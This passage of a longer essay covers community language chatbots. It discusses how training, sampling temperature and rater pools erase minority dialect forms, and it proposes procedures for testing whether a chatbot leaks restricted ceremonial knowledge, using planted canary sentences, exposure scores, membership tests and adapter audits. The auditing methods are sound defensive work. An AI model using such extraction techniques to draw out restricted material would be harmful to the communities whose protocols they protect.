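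This argument is much stronger for everyday language than for restricted stories. A chatbot that teaches greetings, verbs and rabbit snares could help San Pedro's learners without containing anything Esther would want restricted. It would not satisfy someone who objects to any machine speaking the language, or who fears that children will stop visiting their grandparents once they can ask a phone.

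The deadline that people fear, the death of the last speakers, applies more to recording than to training a model. A community with good recordings could still train a chatbot in ten years, or decide again not to. It could refuse the model now and still spend this winter recording. That doesn't help an adult who wants to learn the language this year, or a community that also objects to recordings.

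## What the model says when elders differ on matters open to all

Most of what learners ask a chatbot involves no secrets, but elders can still disagree about the answer. Suppose the community with the river story lives in two villages. People upriver call a ladle *orrel*, and people downriver call it *oskel* (both words are invented). Everyone understands both, and no protocol restricts either. A girl learning the language asks the chatbot in English, "How do you say ladle?" If nobody has decided which word the chatbot should use, its answer will depend mostly on which village supplied more text.

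### How the majority form takes over

Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training data mention a ladle, 900 with *orrel* and 100 with *oskel*. Let p be the probability that the model gives to *orrel* in such a sentence. Training tries to make this average error small:

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 0.9, so a well-trained model gives *oskel* a probability of 10%, even if nobody prefers *orrel*.

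The software then has to pick a word. If it samples faithfully, it picks each word as often as the model's probabilities indicate, and *oskel* appears in 10% of answers. But developers often change the temperature, a setting that makes likely words even likelier when it is below 1 and evens out the odds when it is above 1. At temperature T, the share of answers with *oskel* is

0.1^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

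At temperature 0.5, the probability of *oskel* is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. If the software always picks the most likely word, *oskel* never appears. If 30 learners each asked once, about three would get *oskel* at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, there is a 69% chance that none of them would.

Raising the temperature to 2 would bring *oskel* up to 25%, but no temperature could make it more likely than *orrel*. Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that temperature cannot change the order in which a model ranks its answers. A high temperature also makes plain mistakes more common.

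The model learns from sentences regardless of how many people wrote them. Joseph, who is retired and types quickly, might have written all 900 upriver sentences, while forty people downriver wrote the other 100. Spelling differences can also lead the model to write the less common word. Suppose 600 sentences use the downriver word but spell it three ways, 200 sentences each, and 400 use *orrel*. If the three spellings begin with different tokens, software that always picks the most likely token will write *orrel*.

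New words have a similar problem. If a school committee coins a word for "battery" and prints it in hundreds of exercises, while everyone else uses a borrowed word but seldom writes it down, the model will teach the committee's word.

Something close to this has happened with Romansh, which 40,000 to 60,000 people speak in the Swiss Alps. It has five regional written forms and an official standard, Rumantsch Grischun, designed for government use. Most speakers can at best understand the standard, not speak or write it, but most Romansh text on the web is in it. Earlier machine translation research relied on press releases, blog posts and federal laws, all in the standard, according to *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark with Rumantsch Grischun, Sursilvan, Sutsilvan, Surmiran, Puter* (2025).

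Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate German into Sutsilvan, the form that about 3% of Romansh speakers use. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, from 0 to 100. Gemini scored 10.0 against a Sutsilvan reference and 27.2 against the official standard, which suggests that it mostly wrote the standard form instead of Sutsilvan. Newer Gemini models did better, but the best scored only 17.3 on Sutsilvan.

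Their own model scored 40.5. They had Gemini translate 140 million tokens of human-written Romansh into German, then fine-tuned a translation model on the pairs, with a label for each variety. They also tried the reverse, having Gemini translate German text into Romansh and training on that. Adding this machine-written Romansh lowered the score for Sutsilvan, the smallest variety, to about 12, from the 29.2 they got with human-made translations and dictionaries alone.

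A language programme could do the same damage by letting its chatbot write exercises and then training the next chatbot on them. At temperature 0.5, the odds against *oskel* would rise from 9 to 1 in the original sentences to 81 to 1 in the exercises and 6,561 to 1 in the next chatbot's exercises. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources, warns of this kind of loss and of language models evening out differences in spelling.

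The base model probably can't make up for missing sentences. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested models on the dialect of Mainz, a German city whose carnival speeches are on national television every year. When given a meaning and asked for the dialect word, which is what the girl wants, the models were right 0.56% of the time on average, and the best model 1.51%.

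### How ratings can erase the smaller form

Preference training can make the chatbot use a minority form even less. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers ask people to compare replies, pool their judgements to fit a reward model that predicts which reply people prefer, and train the chatbot to score well on it. A single score doesn't show that the two villages preferred different words.

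Suppose nine in ten raters come from upriver and everyone prefers their own village's word. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for a common form of this training. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its share of the ratings, so the new probability of *oskel* is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

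This has the same effect as setting the temperature to 0.5, because both square the odds. If the programme trained on these ratings and also set the temperature to 0.5, *oskel* would appear about once in 6,500 answers. The people downriver would be disadvantaged both by having written less and by having fewer raters.

With equal numbers of raters from each village, the formula would still leave *oskel* at 10%. Nine in ten raters would have to favour *oskel* just to make the two words equally likely. The paper's experiments with two older models, Llama 2 and OPT, confirmed that this kind of training can discard a minority preference altogether.

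Raters with no stake in the matter may also shift the model towards one variant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which people tended to favour replies that were already likely under a base model, even when the alternatives were equally correct. The same paper found that ordinary fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety and can bring a model closer to the mix in its data. A programme that wants to keep *oskel* at 10% may therefore do better to stop after fine-tuning, or to have raters compare only replies in their own dialect.

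Disagreements are also hard to interpret when the panel is small. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, had three raters for each post, too few to tell whether a 2–1 split was a real difference in judgement or one person misreading. If two upriver raters and one downriver rater vote on *oskel*, a majority vote will mark it as an error, but recording each rater's village would show that it isn't one.

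### Three designs for a model that serves people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment is research on how a model should treat disagreement among the people it serves. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out three designs.

| Design | What the girl sees | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Give all reasonable answers | "People upriver say *orrel*. People downriver say *oskel*." | Which answers are reasonable |
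| Follow a chosen perspective | "*Oskel*," if she asked for the downriver word | Which perspectives to offer |
| Match the spread of views | "*Orrel*" nine times in ten, otherwise "*oskel*" | Whose usage to match |

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is some, but inconclusive, evidence for it or if a significant share of people would agree with it. *Oskel* qualifies if the programme sets the threshold at 5% of sentences, but not at 15%. The people who set the threshold therefore decide the dispute in advance, and counting speakers instead of sentences could reverse the result.

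Chatbots don't represent differing views well on political and moral questions. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,208 Americans write their own views on some of 60 questions and then rate how well eight models' replies represented them. A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it rated a reply at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints, and even the best replies from all eight together covered only 69%. Giving both words for a ladle is much easier, since they fit on one line, but a language programme could still use this method by asking people downriver, rather than the developer, whether the chatbot's replies represent how they talk.

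Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with results from an earlier study of political slant. People had tended to judge the models that covered more views as more slanted. The comparison included only seven models and 15 questions, so it is weak evidence, but elders could react the same way. Someone upriver who has never seen *oskel* in print may think the chatbot is trying to promote it by including it.

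A programme could start by giving the model a written instruction to offer both words. In *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests on health questions, prompting alone covered more values than a complex method that combined several models. If instructions fail, the programme could try the approach in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains one small model to give several perspectives. The instruction may work less well once a learner mentions her family. For example, a girl who writes that her grandmother says *oskel* might never be told about *orrel*. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views after users revealed their own.

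She may be content with that, since she presumably wants to talk to her grandmother. The model would serve her best by following a chosen perspective, if it can. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the answer has to match what the people concerned say, not merely change. Gemini's attempts at Sutsilvan failed that test. Showing a chatbot a page of downriver sentences may not help much. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models with their base models on tasks that required adapting to examples. Chat training lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. The paper's training method usually restored the lost ability.

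The learner also has to know which perspective to ask for. If her grandmother left for boarding school at six and never said which village she came from, the learner can't choose. The roadmap paper adds that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. For example, one downriver family may have said *orrel* for generations.

Matching the spread of views works badly for a single question. The girl gets one word with no hint that there is another. If she asks again next week, she may get the other and conclude that the chatbot is unreliable. About three learners in a class of thirty would learn *oskel*, and an upriver teacher might mark them wrong. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this design mainly for simulating or studying a population. In a language course, it would suit listening exercises, where learners need to recognise both words and hear many sentences.

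It is also hard to get a model to give answers in set proportions by asking it to. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 trials. When they reversed the percentages, it always answered B. It could still state the 70–30 split correctly when asked to describe the distribution. No available temperature setting would have fixed the problem. In one family of models with every training stage released, the mismatch grew with each stage of chat training. A programme that wants exact proportions can have ordinary software draw a random number and tell the model which word to use.

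Training can bring a model's answers closer to the spread of opinion in a population. Jo fine-tuned a Llama model with only a billion weights on the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between the model's spread and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole set of questions. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively, which would matter in a chatbot that also tells stories.

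A model can match a community's answers overall and still make the mistake the community cares about. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups still gets the correct total of 50%. In the ladle case, a chatbot could give upriver learners mostly *oskel* and downriver learners mostly *orrel* while a report on its overall accuracy showed no error.

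### Building for one dialect

Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato avoided some of these problems by building for one dialect from the start. Te Hiku Media had already made a good synthetic Māori voice, but it is distinctly northern. A University of Waikato student project description, *A new reo Māori AI Voice*, raised the question of what would happen if the iwi of Waikato or Maniapoto wanted their own. Kingsley Eng, a master's student under Keegan, then built one.

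The speaker is Ngaringi Katipa, a translator, educator and language mentor. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026, reposted by Telkom University), Katipa first recorded 4.5 hours of audio by reading passages from books. Keegan's brother Peter, an expert in Māori linguistics, then supplied a list of words and sentences, including very rare words. The final set was 7 hours and 45 minutes long, whereas developers usually recommend hundreds of hours.

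Eng got much better results by converting the text into symbols for sounds before training. Vowel length changes meaning in Māori. For example, *keke* means cake, *kēkē* means armpit and *kekē* means to creak. The symbols mark these differences, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Piper worked best of the three systems Eng tried, and it can run on a local computer without an internet connection.

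The voice had a word error rate of 6.78%, which is good by current standards. In a listening test, 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives, told real recordings from synthetic ones 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the voice is clear and sounds much like Katipa, but an error rate counts wrong words and would not reveal drift toward the standard language. A professional evaluator also judged the voice's pronunciation during development, which is a better check on dialect.

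The university's *A voice for the future* (2025) gives Keegan's reasons. He thinks support in another dialect is better than none, but that young people connect more strongly with a voice from their own area. He also told Eley (2026), in *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led 'sovereign AI'*, that dialects carry a richness that a general, common Māori often lacks. Soutar makes a related point about ancestry in Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024): "It's strange to speak about your own history in someone else's voice."

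Choosing one dialect still left one woman's speech representing a whole region. Keegan says that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules and to the collective from a Māori point of view. He is discussing guardianship with Katipa's three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and has not released the model publicly. If the iwi disagreed about a pronunciation, they would have to decide among themselves whose to use.

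Keegan hopes that each iwi will eventually have its own language model, such as one for Maniapoto and another for Tūhoe. Each iwi could then decide how its model speaks, but the available text would be divided among them, and Waikato's earlier chat models performed poorly even with Māori text from every source the team could find. One shared model could be a compromise, since the Romansh project's model learned six varieties from labelled text. The project didn't compare it with six separate models, so it's unclear how much training on one variety improved results in the others. A shared model would also need a shared owner, which Keegan wants to avoid.

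Communities could also set different rules for what a chatbot accepts and what it writes. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) cites a survey in which German dialect speakers were more interested in tools that understand dialect than in tools that produce it. A chatbot could accept both *orrel* and *oskel* from anyone, even before the villages agree on what it should write back.

### Naming who says what

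The model can also name the person who gave each version: "Joseph, from upriver, says *orrel*. Ruth, from downriver, says *oskel*." The girl learns both words and whom to ask for more. Some people want more detail. Hawaiian educators, for example, have asked to see who taught a source's author.

The names should come from records in the document store, not the model's memory, because a fine-tuned model could easily credit Ruth with Joseph's word. An elder would have good reason to be angry about that, especially if they had spent years correcting that word.

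Names are even more useful for stories. Suppose three elders tell an open story about how Otter lost her coat.

| | How did she lose it? | When? | Did she get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First elder | She gave it away | At night | Yes |
| Second elder | She gave it away | By day | No |
| Third elder | Someone stole it | At night | No |

An editor who settled each point by majority would write that Otter gave her coat away at night and never got it back, a combination that none of the three elders tells. A chatbot told to combine the tellings might do the same, so here too it should keep the versions separate.

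But some elders will not want their names in a chatbot. At San Ramón, a painter's family still suffered for ceremonial paintings he had sold, and even someone who only supplied words for kitchen tools might not want strangers to know that they speak the language. Others may dislike having learners quote them against their neighbours. As with the record of a ruling, leaving out a name may not hide the speaker's identity, and the programme may have to remove a name after the speaker dies. It can ask each speaker whether to use their name, their village or neither, and ask again from time to time.

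Beginners often want one answer. A girl learning twenty kitchen words for Friday doesn't need two forms of each word and background on the elders who use them. The chatbot could give her the form her teacher uses and put the other behind a link. But most learners won't follow the link, so the default will shape how they speak. If upriver people run the school, the minority form may fade almost as quickly as it would without any label. The villages could choose the default together, or let each class choose its own.

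The hardest objection comes from elders who think that one version is wrong. Joseph may believe that *oskel* began as a missionary's mistake. If the chatbot presents both words as correct, it contradicts him, and he may feel that a machine has overruled him in front of the children. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that giving every reasonable answer can create a false balance, and suggest showing how much support each one has. But here the support depends on whether the programme counts sentences or the people who wrote them. Nine in ten sentences could use *orrel* even though forty of the forty-one writers use *oskel*, if the remaining writer produced most of the sentences.

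The chatbot could instead report only where people use each word, without calling either correct. Joseph can accept that people downriver say *oskel*, even if he disapproves. He may still object to teaching the word at all, much as speakers in the Village of Tewa might object to a dictionary that lists Hopi loanwords. The programme could record his objection next to the word, with his name if he wants, and let Ruth reply. Teachers and older students would probably find that exchange more interesting than the word itself, but a beginner who read it in her first week might conclude that anything she says will offend someone.

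## How a community could check that the model keeps to its protocols

The language programme can check how its chatbot handles *orrel* and *oskel* by reading a few replies aloud in both villages. It can't check Esther's part of the river story this way, because everyone in the room would hear any leak. No community seems to have published a leak test of its own model. The procedure below adapts methods from computer security, most of which assume a company with one owner and one administrator, whereas the programme has a few staff and a few custodians.

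### The procedure

1. List the protocols. For each item, note its access group, any season or other condition, and who may know that it exists.
2. Write questions about each item, including open ones. Each item needs a direct question, such as "How did the river leave its bed?", and an indirect one, such as "Write a school play about our river."
3. Put every question into the community's language and the language its neighbours use.
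4. Ask every question through a test account for each kind of user.
5. Count leaks and over-refusals separately.
6. Put the same questions to the base model.
7. Repeat the test after every change.

Suppose the programme picks 50 items, of which 20 are open to everyone, 15 are for members and 15 are for initiates. Two questions about each item, each asked in two languages, make 200 questions. Asking them all as a stranger, as an uninitiated member and as an initiate produces 600 replies. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

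| Who asks | Questions to refuse | Leaks | Questions to answer | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 120 | 2 | 80 | 6 |
| Uninitiated member | 60 | 3 | 140 | 28 |
| Initiate | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50 |

The leak rate is 5 out of 180, or 2.8%, and the over-refusal rate is 84 out of 420, or 20%. A single score would hide both rates. This model handled 85% of the questions correctly, but a model that told everybody everything would score 70%, and one that refused everything would score 30% with no leaks. The breakdown also helps in finding what to fix. Initiates may hear every item, yet the chatbot refused them a quarter of the time, so perhaps it doesn't always recognise their accounts.

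Testing some protocols takes more than one question. For the heron story, testers can change the date and the snow setting on a test copy and ask again. To imitate a shared tablet, they can ask as an initiate, log out, and ask the chatbot as a stranger what it just said. To check for clues that combine, they can ask about white clay and then about initiation. Replies to the same question can also vary, so testers should ask important questions several times.

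Testers can trace the source of a leak by questioning the base model alone, then the fine-tuned model, then the whole system with its document store. If the leak first appears when they connect the store, someone has probably mislabelled a chunk. If the base model already leaks, the source lies outside the community's files. But a base model may have been trained on an English ethnography and be unable to repeat its contents in the community's language until it is fine-tuned. Testers who asked only in that language would blame the programme's own data, so they need to ask in English too. They should run the base model on their own computer so that nobody else sees the questions.

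Even small changes, such as compressing the model, adding grammar lessons, changing a label or upgrading the software, can affect what the chatbot tells each person. The panels should keep some of their test questions secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the chatbot to pass the test.

### Keeping the test from spreading the secret

A test question such as "Do initiates gather at Otter Bend?" reveals the secret to anyone who reads the list of questions. The chatbot's reply may reveal more, and the server may keep both in a log that a contractor can open.

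Only people in an item's access group should write, ask and score the questions about it, because they would learn nothing new from a leak. Esther and another initiate would test the initiates' items, using an account with a stranger's permissions to see what a stranger would see. A men's panel would test the men's songs, and a women's panel would test the women's songs.

The test accounts could give each of those two panels access to the other's songs. To find out whether men can get the women's songs, the women have to log in with a man's permissions, which would also open the men's songs to them. To prevent this, the men can first remove their songs from the test copy, or the programme can replace them with invented ones. The men's panel would need its own copy without the women's songs.

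Each panel should work on a computer with no network connection and save the replies to a drive that the panel keeps. The panel can give the programme a neutral item code and the counts, such as "Item 14: 3 leaks in 40 questions". A developer can then remove item 14 from the training data without reading it. The counts should stay offline as well, since a thief could use a list of items that leak to decide which to try first.

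### Planted test sentences

Much of the testing can be done without real secrets. The programme can add invented sentences to the training data, label them as restricted, and check whether the model reveals them. Security researchers call such sentences canaries. Suppose Ruth makes up a ceremony and writes, "At the Feast of Kettles the third singer carries a blue spoon." The programme labels the sentence "initiates only" and trains a model on it along with the rest of the data. If someone using a stranger's account can get the chatbot to mention the blue spoon, real restricted knowledge may leak the same way. Because the ceremony is invented, anyone may read the chatbot's reply.

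Esther should check the sentences first, in case Ruth has invented something close to the truth. But if Esther crosses out a sentence, Ruth learns that it was close. Instead, Ruth could write 60 sentences, and Esther could remove 20 before returning the rest. The 20 would include any that worry her, with the others chosen at random.

A model can retain a trace of a sentence without repeating it. To measure the trace, testers make a list of possible endings. Ten colours and ten objects give 100, from "blue spoon" to "green ladle". The testers compute how probable the model finds each ending and rank them. The exposure of the true ending is

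log₂ N − log₂ r

where N is the number of endings and r is the true one's rank. If "blue spoon" comes first, its exposure is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. If it comes fiftieth, its exposure is 1, roughly what a model that had never seen the sentence would get.

The result depends heavily on how testers plant the sentences. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B on bank customers' questions and planted four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.29. In one version, the customer's message included the code and the model's reply repeated it. Even though each code appeared 64 times, its median exposure was below 1.2 when the testers hid it from the message. In the other version, the code appeared only in the reply, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances. The first model had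 learned to copy the code from the message, and when the testers put a different code there, it always wrote the new one.

A language programme could make this mistake by planting the blue spoon in spelling exercises, where the learner's sentence and the corrected one both contain it. The model would probably retain little, and the programme might conclude that the river story was safe. But if the story appears in the training data as the answer to "How did the river leave its bed?", it resembles the second version. The planted sentences should therefore take the same form as the real material. To distinguish copying from memory, testers should also ask with the secret shown, hidden and replaced, as Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend.

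Whether planted codes had higher exposure early or late in training depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments at each training step. When the rate stayed constant, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.68 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.29 if they came in the last fifth. When the rate shrank during training, the figures were 8.76 and 1.32. Exposure also depended on how often the other codes appeared. Codes planted four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every code appeared four times, and 13.29 when the run mixed codes with different numbers of appearances. If the river story is in five texts, each planted sentence should appear five times, spread through the training in the same way as the story.

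Some sentences are easy to guess, so testers also need controls that the model never sees. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model invent 6,000 texts without showing it the private data they wanted to protect. They planted half of them among a company's emails, trained an adapter for Google's Gemma 3, and held back the other half. They scored each text c by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability:

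s(c) = log p_tuned(c) − log p_base(c)

If the planted texts score higher than the controls, the model has retained something. The team also gave the model the first 50 tokens of a text and checked whether it could supply the next ten.

Their main test repeated each of 3,000 planted texts ten times, making 30,000 examples, more than twice the whole Hula collection. A small programme could pair up Ruth's 40 sentences, plant one from each pair at random and keep the other as a control. If the model had retained nothing, each planted sentence would have a 50% chance of outscoring its partner. Planted sentences would then win 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time, so 15 wins would be good evidence that the model had retained something from them.

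The chatbot's own writing can carry such traces too. Mitchell and colleagues had their fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on them, and reconstructed some of the planted texts from the second model. A programme that publishes exercises its chatbot writes could test them the same way.

Mitchell's team prefers to plant the invented sentences in the training data of the model that people will use, so that the test covers that model. A community has more reason to plant them in a separate copy, trained the same way and deleted afterwards, because otherwise the chatbot may teach children that the invented Feast of Kettles is real. The copy may differ slightly from the real model, but training a second small model costs little. Someone should also keep a list of the inventions with the training files, so that a reader in fifty years does not mistake the feast for a lost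 tradition.

Planted sentences can't detect a wrong label on a real story, restricted knowledge in the base model, or two open texts that together reveal a secret. Only people who know the real material can find those problems. Both teams also caution against reading too much into a good result. Mitchell writes that low measured leakage is "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for calling a model private, and Schwarzschild's team points out that a model may reveal a code under one set of questions but not another.

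### How many questions are enough

Suppose the panels ask 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and find no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the programme can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do at a meeting.

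One percent is not very low. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak in 500 such questions is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

or about 99%, and the average number of leaks is five. A class of 25 children who each asked one such question a day would reach 500 in 20 school days.

To keep the chance of any leak in 500 questions down to 5%, the model could leak on only about 0.01% of questions. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 29,000 questions without a leak. If asking and scoring each one took two minutes, the custodians would need almost 1,000 hours. For planted sentences, software could ask that many questions in about a day, at three seconds each, and search the replies for "blue spoon". The search would miss paraphrases, such as a reply in which the singer carried something sky-coloured for stirring soup, so people should still read a sample.

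The 300 questions also have to be representative of what people ask. Testing 300 rewordings of one question would reveal little about how the model answers others. The programme could collect real questions from learners, with their permission, and draw from those at random. The 600 replies in the earlier table come from a test for finding weak points. They aren't a representative sample, because they include four versions of each question and count every item equally, however rarely anyone asks about it.

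Dividing the questions among audiences weakens the result for each. With 100 questions for each of three groups and no leaks, the limit for any one group is about 3%. One leak in 300 questions raises the overall limit to about 1.6%. These figures don't cover a determined person who tries one trick after another, so each panel should also spend an afternoon trying to trick the chatbot and report the results separately.

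Agnes, who thinks the heron story may be told on a screen in July, could probably accept a 1% leak rate for winter stories. Esther has no reason to accept that rate for initiates' knowledge, and no test that a small community could run would show that the rate is much lower. Both are strong reasons to keep her part of the story out of any model or store that other people use.

### Measuring whether access groups are separate

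If the programme uses adapters, it can also check that the system loads the right one. Jayaraman and colleagues designed an audit that works like step 4 of the procedure. An auditor asks a question as a user allowed to read the relevant documents, then again as a user allowed to read none of them. The difference between the two results is the access advantage, which the researchers measure in two ways.

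The utility gap index compares the quality of the answers. Let Uᵢ be the share of questions about group i's documents that the model answers correctly with group i's adapter, and Uⱼ the share it answers correctly with group j's adapter. The gap for that pair is

|Uᵢ − Uⱼ|

and the index is the average over all pairs of groups. For people with access to one topic, exact answers on the ten-topic set showed a gap of up to about 0.5. The team treats a gap above 0.2 in exact answers as enough to conclude that the controls are working.

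The domain distinguishability index uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. The auditor takes training texts from two groups, switches on one group's adapter, and measures how well a statistical test can identify the texts that adapter learned from. On the usual scale, 1 means perfect identification and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The index can detect separation that the answers don't show. When the team divided a set of medical questions into artificial groups with similar contents, the utility gap was close to zero because each adapter had learned much the same material. The distinguishability index for a Llama model was still between 0.77 and 1.00, depending on the test. The team prefers the index for that reason, but acknowledges that it is "only as good as the best possible" test of this kind.

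Neither index is a leak rate. Suppose one chatbot answers 90% of questions about initiates' knowledge correctly for initiates and 30% for strangers, while another answers 60% for initiates and none for strangers. Both have a gap of 60 percentage points, but only the first reveals initiates' knowledge to strangers. The formula also takes the absolute value of the gap, so a system that mixed up its adapters and gave the initiates' answers to strangers could get the same score as one that worked. *PermDoRA* (2026), a later study of interference between adapters, uses a version of the gap that can be negative. The simplest remedy is to report the figure for each group alongside the difference.

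Both indexes also assume that the two groups share no documents, but initiates are allowed to hear everything that other members are. The programme should therefore limit the comparison to items that only initiates may hear.

### What membership tests can and cannot show

The distinguishability index depends on membership tests, which try to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most of them use the probability that the model assigns to the text, on the theory that this is higher for text the model was trained on. A community might use such a test to find out whether a company's base model was trained on a book of the community's ceremonies, or whether its own model still holds a story that the custodians have withdrawn.

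The tests are weak on the company's model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that these tests often fail on large base models. Some apparent successes came from differences between the training texts and the comparison texts. If all the training texts are older, for example, a test may detect only the difference in age.

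Even a high score wouldn't prove that the company trained its model on the text, as Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. An accuser would need to know how often the test gives a high score when the text wasn't in the training data. The Acoma origin myth, for instance, could score high on a model trained only on reviews and quotations of it. Measuring that error rate would mean retraining the company's model without the text, which almost nobody can do.

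A poster on the same work lists possible ways around this, including random planted text and word-for-word extraction. The programme could write 1,000 versions of a harmless sentence that differ only in a random code, pick one at random, and publish it on its website. If a company's model later assigns that version the highest probability of the 1,000, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 1,000. This would show that the company took text from the website, but not whether it used a book printed in 1942. If the model recited a long passage from the book word for word, that would be much better evidence than a probability score, but only someone entitled to know the passage should check it.

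Membership tests work much better on fine-tuned models, which see a small set of texts, often several times. Adapters may memorise less than full fine-tuning does. But a test that does well overall can be useless for a single text. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) found that the randomness of training makes many individual verdicts no more reliable than a coin flip. If the programme withdrew forty stories and trained a new adapter, a test might show that the adapter still held traces of the forty as a group, but it couldn't reliably show whether the river story was among them. The list of files used to train the new adapter would be better evidence of that, provided someone had kept it properly.

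### Auditing tools designed by teachers in Hawaiʻi

Planned tests will miss some faults that people notice in everyday use. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and the state is encouraging them to use AI. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues asked teachers what they would want from a tool for checking a chatbot. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one with a Hawaiian immersion programme. Two of the nine researchers are Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian).

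All but one of the educators had used AI, and 15 had used it for teaching. Half had seen biased output. One asked ChatGPT to organise the moʻolelo, or traditional stories, for the school year, and noticed that it confused the story of how Maui found the islands with the one about the sun.

The researchers showed workshop participants a maths problem about picking pineapples, a conversation with a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a Hawaiian classroom and an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Many found the pineapple problem offensive because of the plantations' part in colonisation, but some in the second workshop saw no bias. People in that workshop also hadn't heard of the stamp, so they couldn't tell that the picture was wrong. A Native Hawaiian participant in the fourth workshop thought many teachers new to the islands would use such a picture without questioning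 it.

The educators then designed their own tools. The first two workshops sketched as many ideas as they could, and the other two developed some of them into storyboards. Three kinds of tool came up repeatedly:

- one that traces a reply to its sources, and each source's author to that author's teachers
- one that shows whose perspectives a reply includes and whose are missing
- one that flags false or stereotyped replies, and lets pupils flag them too

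The first differs most from ordinary fact-checking, because practitioners interpret a proverb or a moʻolelo in different ways and there may be no single correct version to check against. One educator wanted to know about an author, "who was their kumu?", or teacher, because without that "you wouldn't trust it". A citation with only a title and a date would not have included that information.

Workshop participants disagreed about who should run such a tool. Those in the fourth workshop favoured state education officials, such as the Office of Hawaiian Education. Those in the third wanted no government or political involvement, and those in the first were interested in letting each school decide. State officials could make every school act on a warning, but they would hold the records of Hawaiian teachers' objections. If each school decides, one may approve a story that another has flagged.

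Zhao and colleagues combined the ideas into a proposed browser extension. A teacher could trace a source, flag a reply and explain what was wrong with it, and less experienced reviewers could pass difficult cases to people who knew more. When reviewers disagreed, the tool would record each one's reasoning. The reports would stay on local computers, open only to a trusted community. The researchers first planned to build a general tool for educators across Hawaiʻi, but the workshops convinced them that it would treat knowledge that belongs to particular places and families as if it were the same everywhere.

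The participants were volunteers from elementary schools on one island, and they discussed misrepresentation rather than secrets. If the leaked knowledge is restricted, sharing reports about it would spread it further. If a pupil flags a reply about Otter Bend, the tool should send it only to the initiates' panel. Ranking reviewers by experience would also need an exception, because a beginner who is an initiate is allowed to read replies that the most experienced teacher is not.

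### When panels disagree about a leak

Joseph would let the chatbot tell young members whom to ask about Otter Bend, but Esther wants it to say nothing on the subject. So if the chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old, "Ask Esther about that," Esther counts the reply as a leak and Joseph doesn't. Suppose each of them leads a panel of initiates, and both panels score the same 200 replies to uninitiated members from each of two models (the figures are invented).

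| | Esther's panel | Joseph's panel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 36 leaks (18%) | 4 leaks (2%) | 10% |
| Second model | 20 leaks (10%) | 20 leaks (10%) | 10% |

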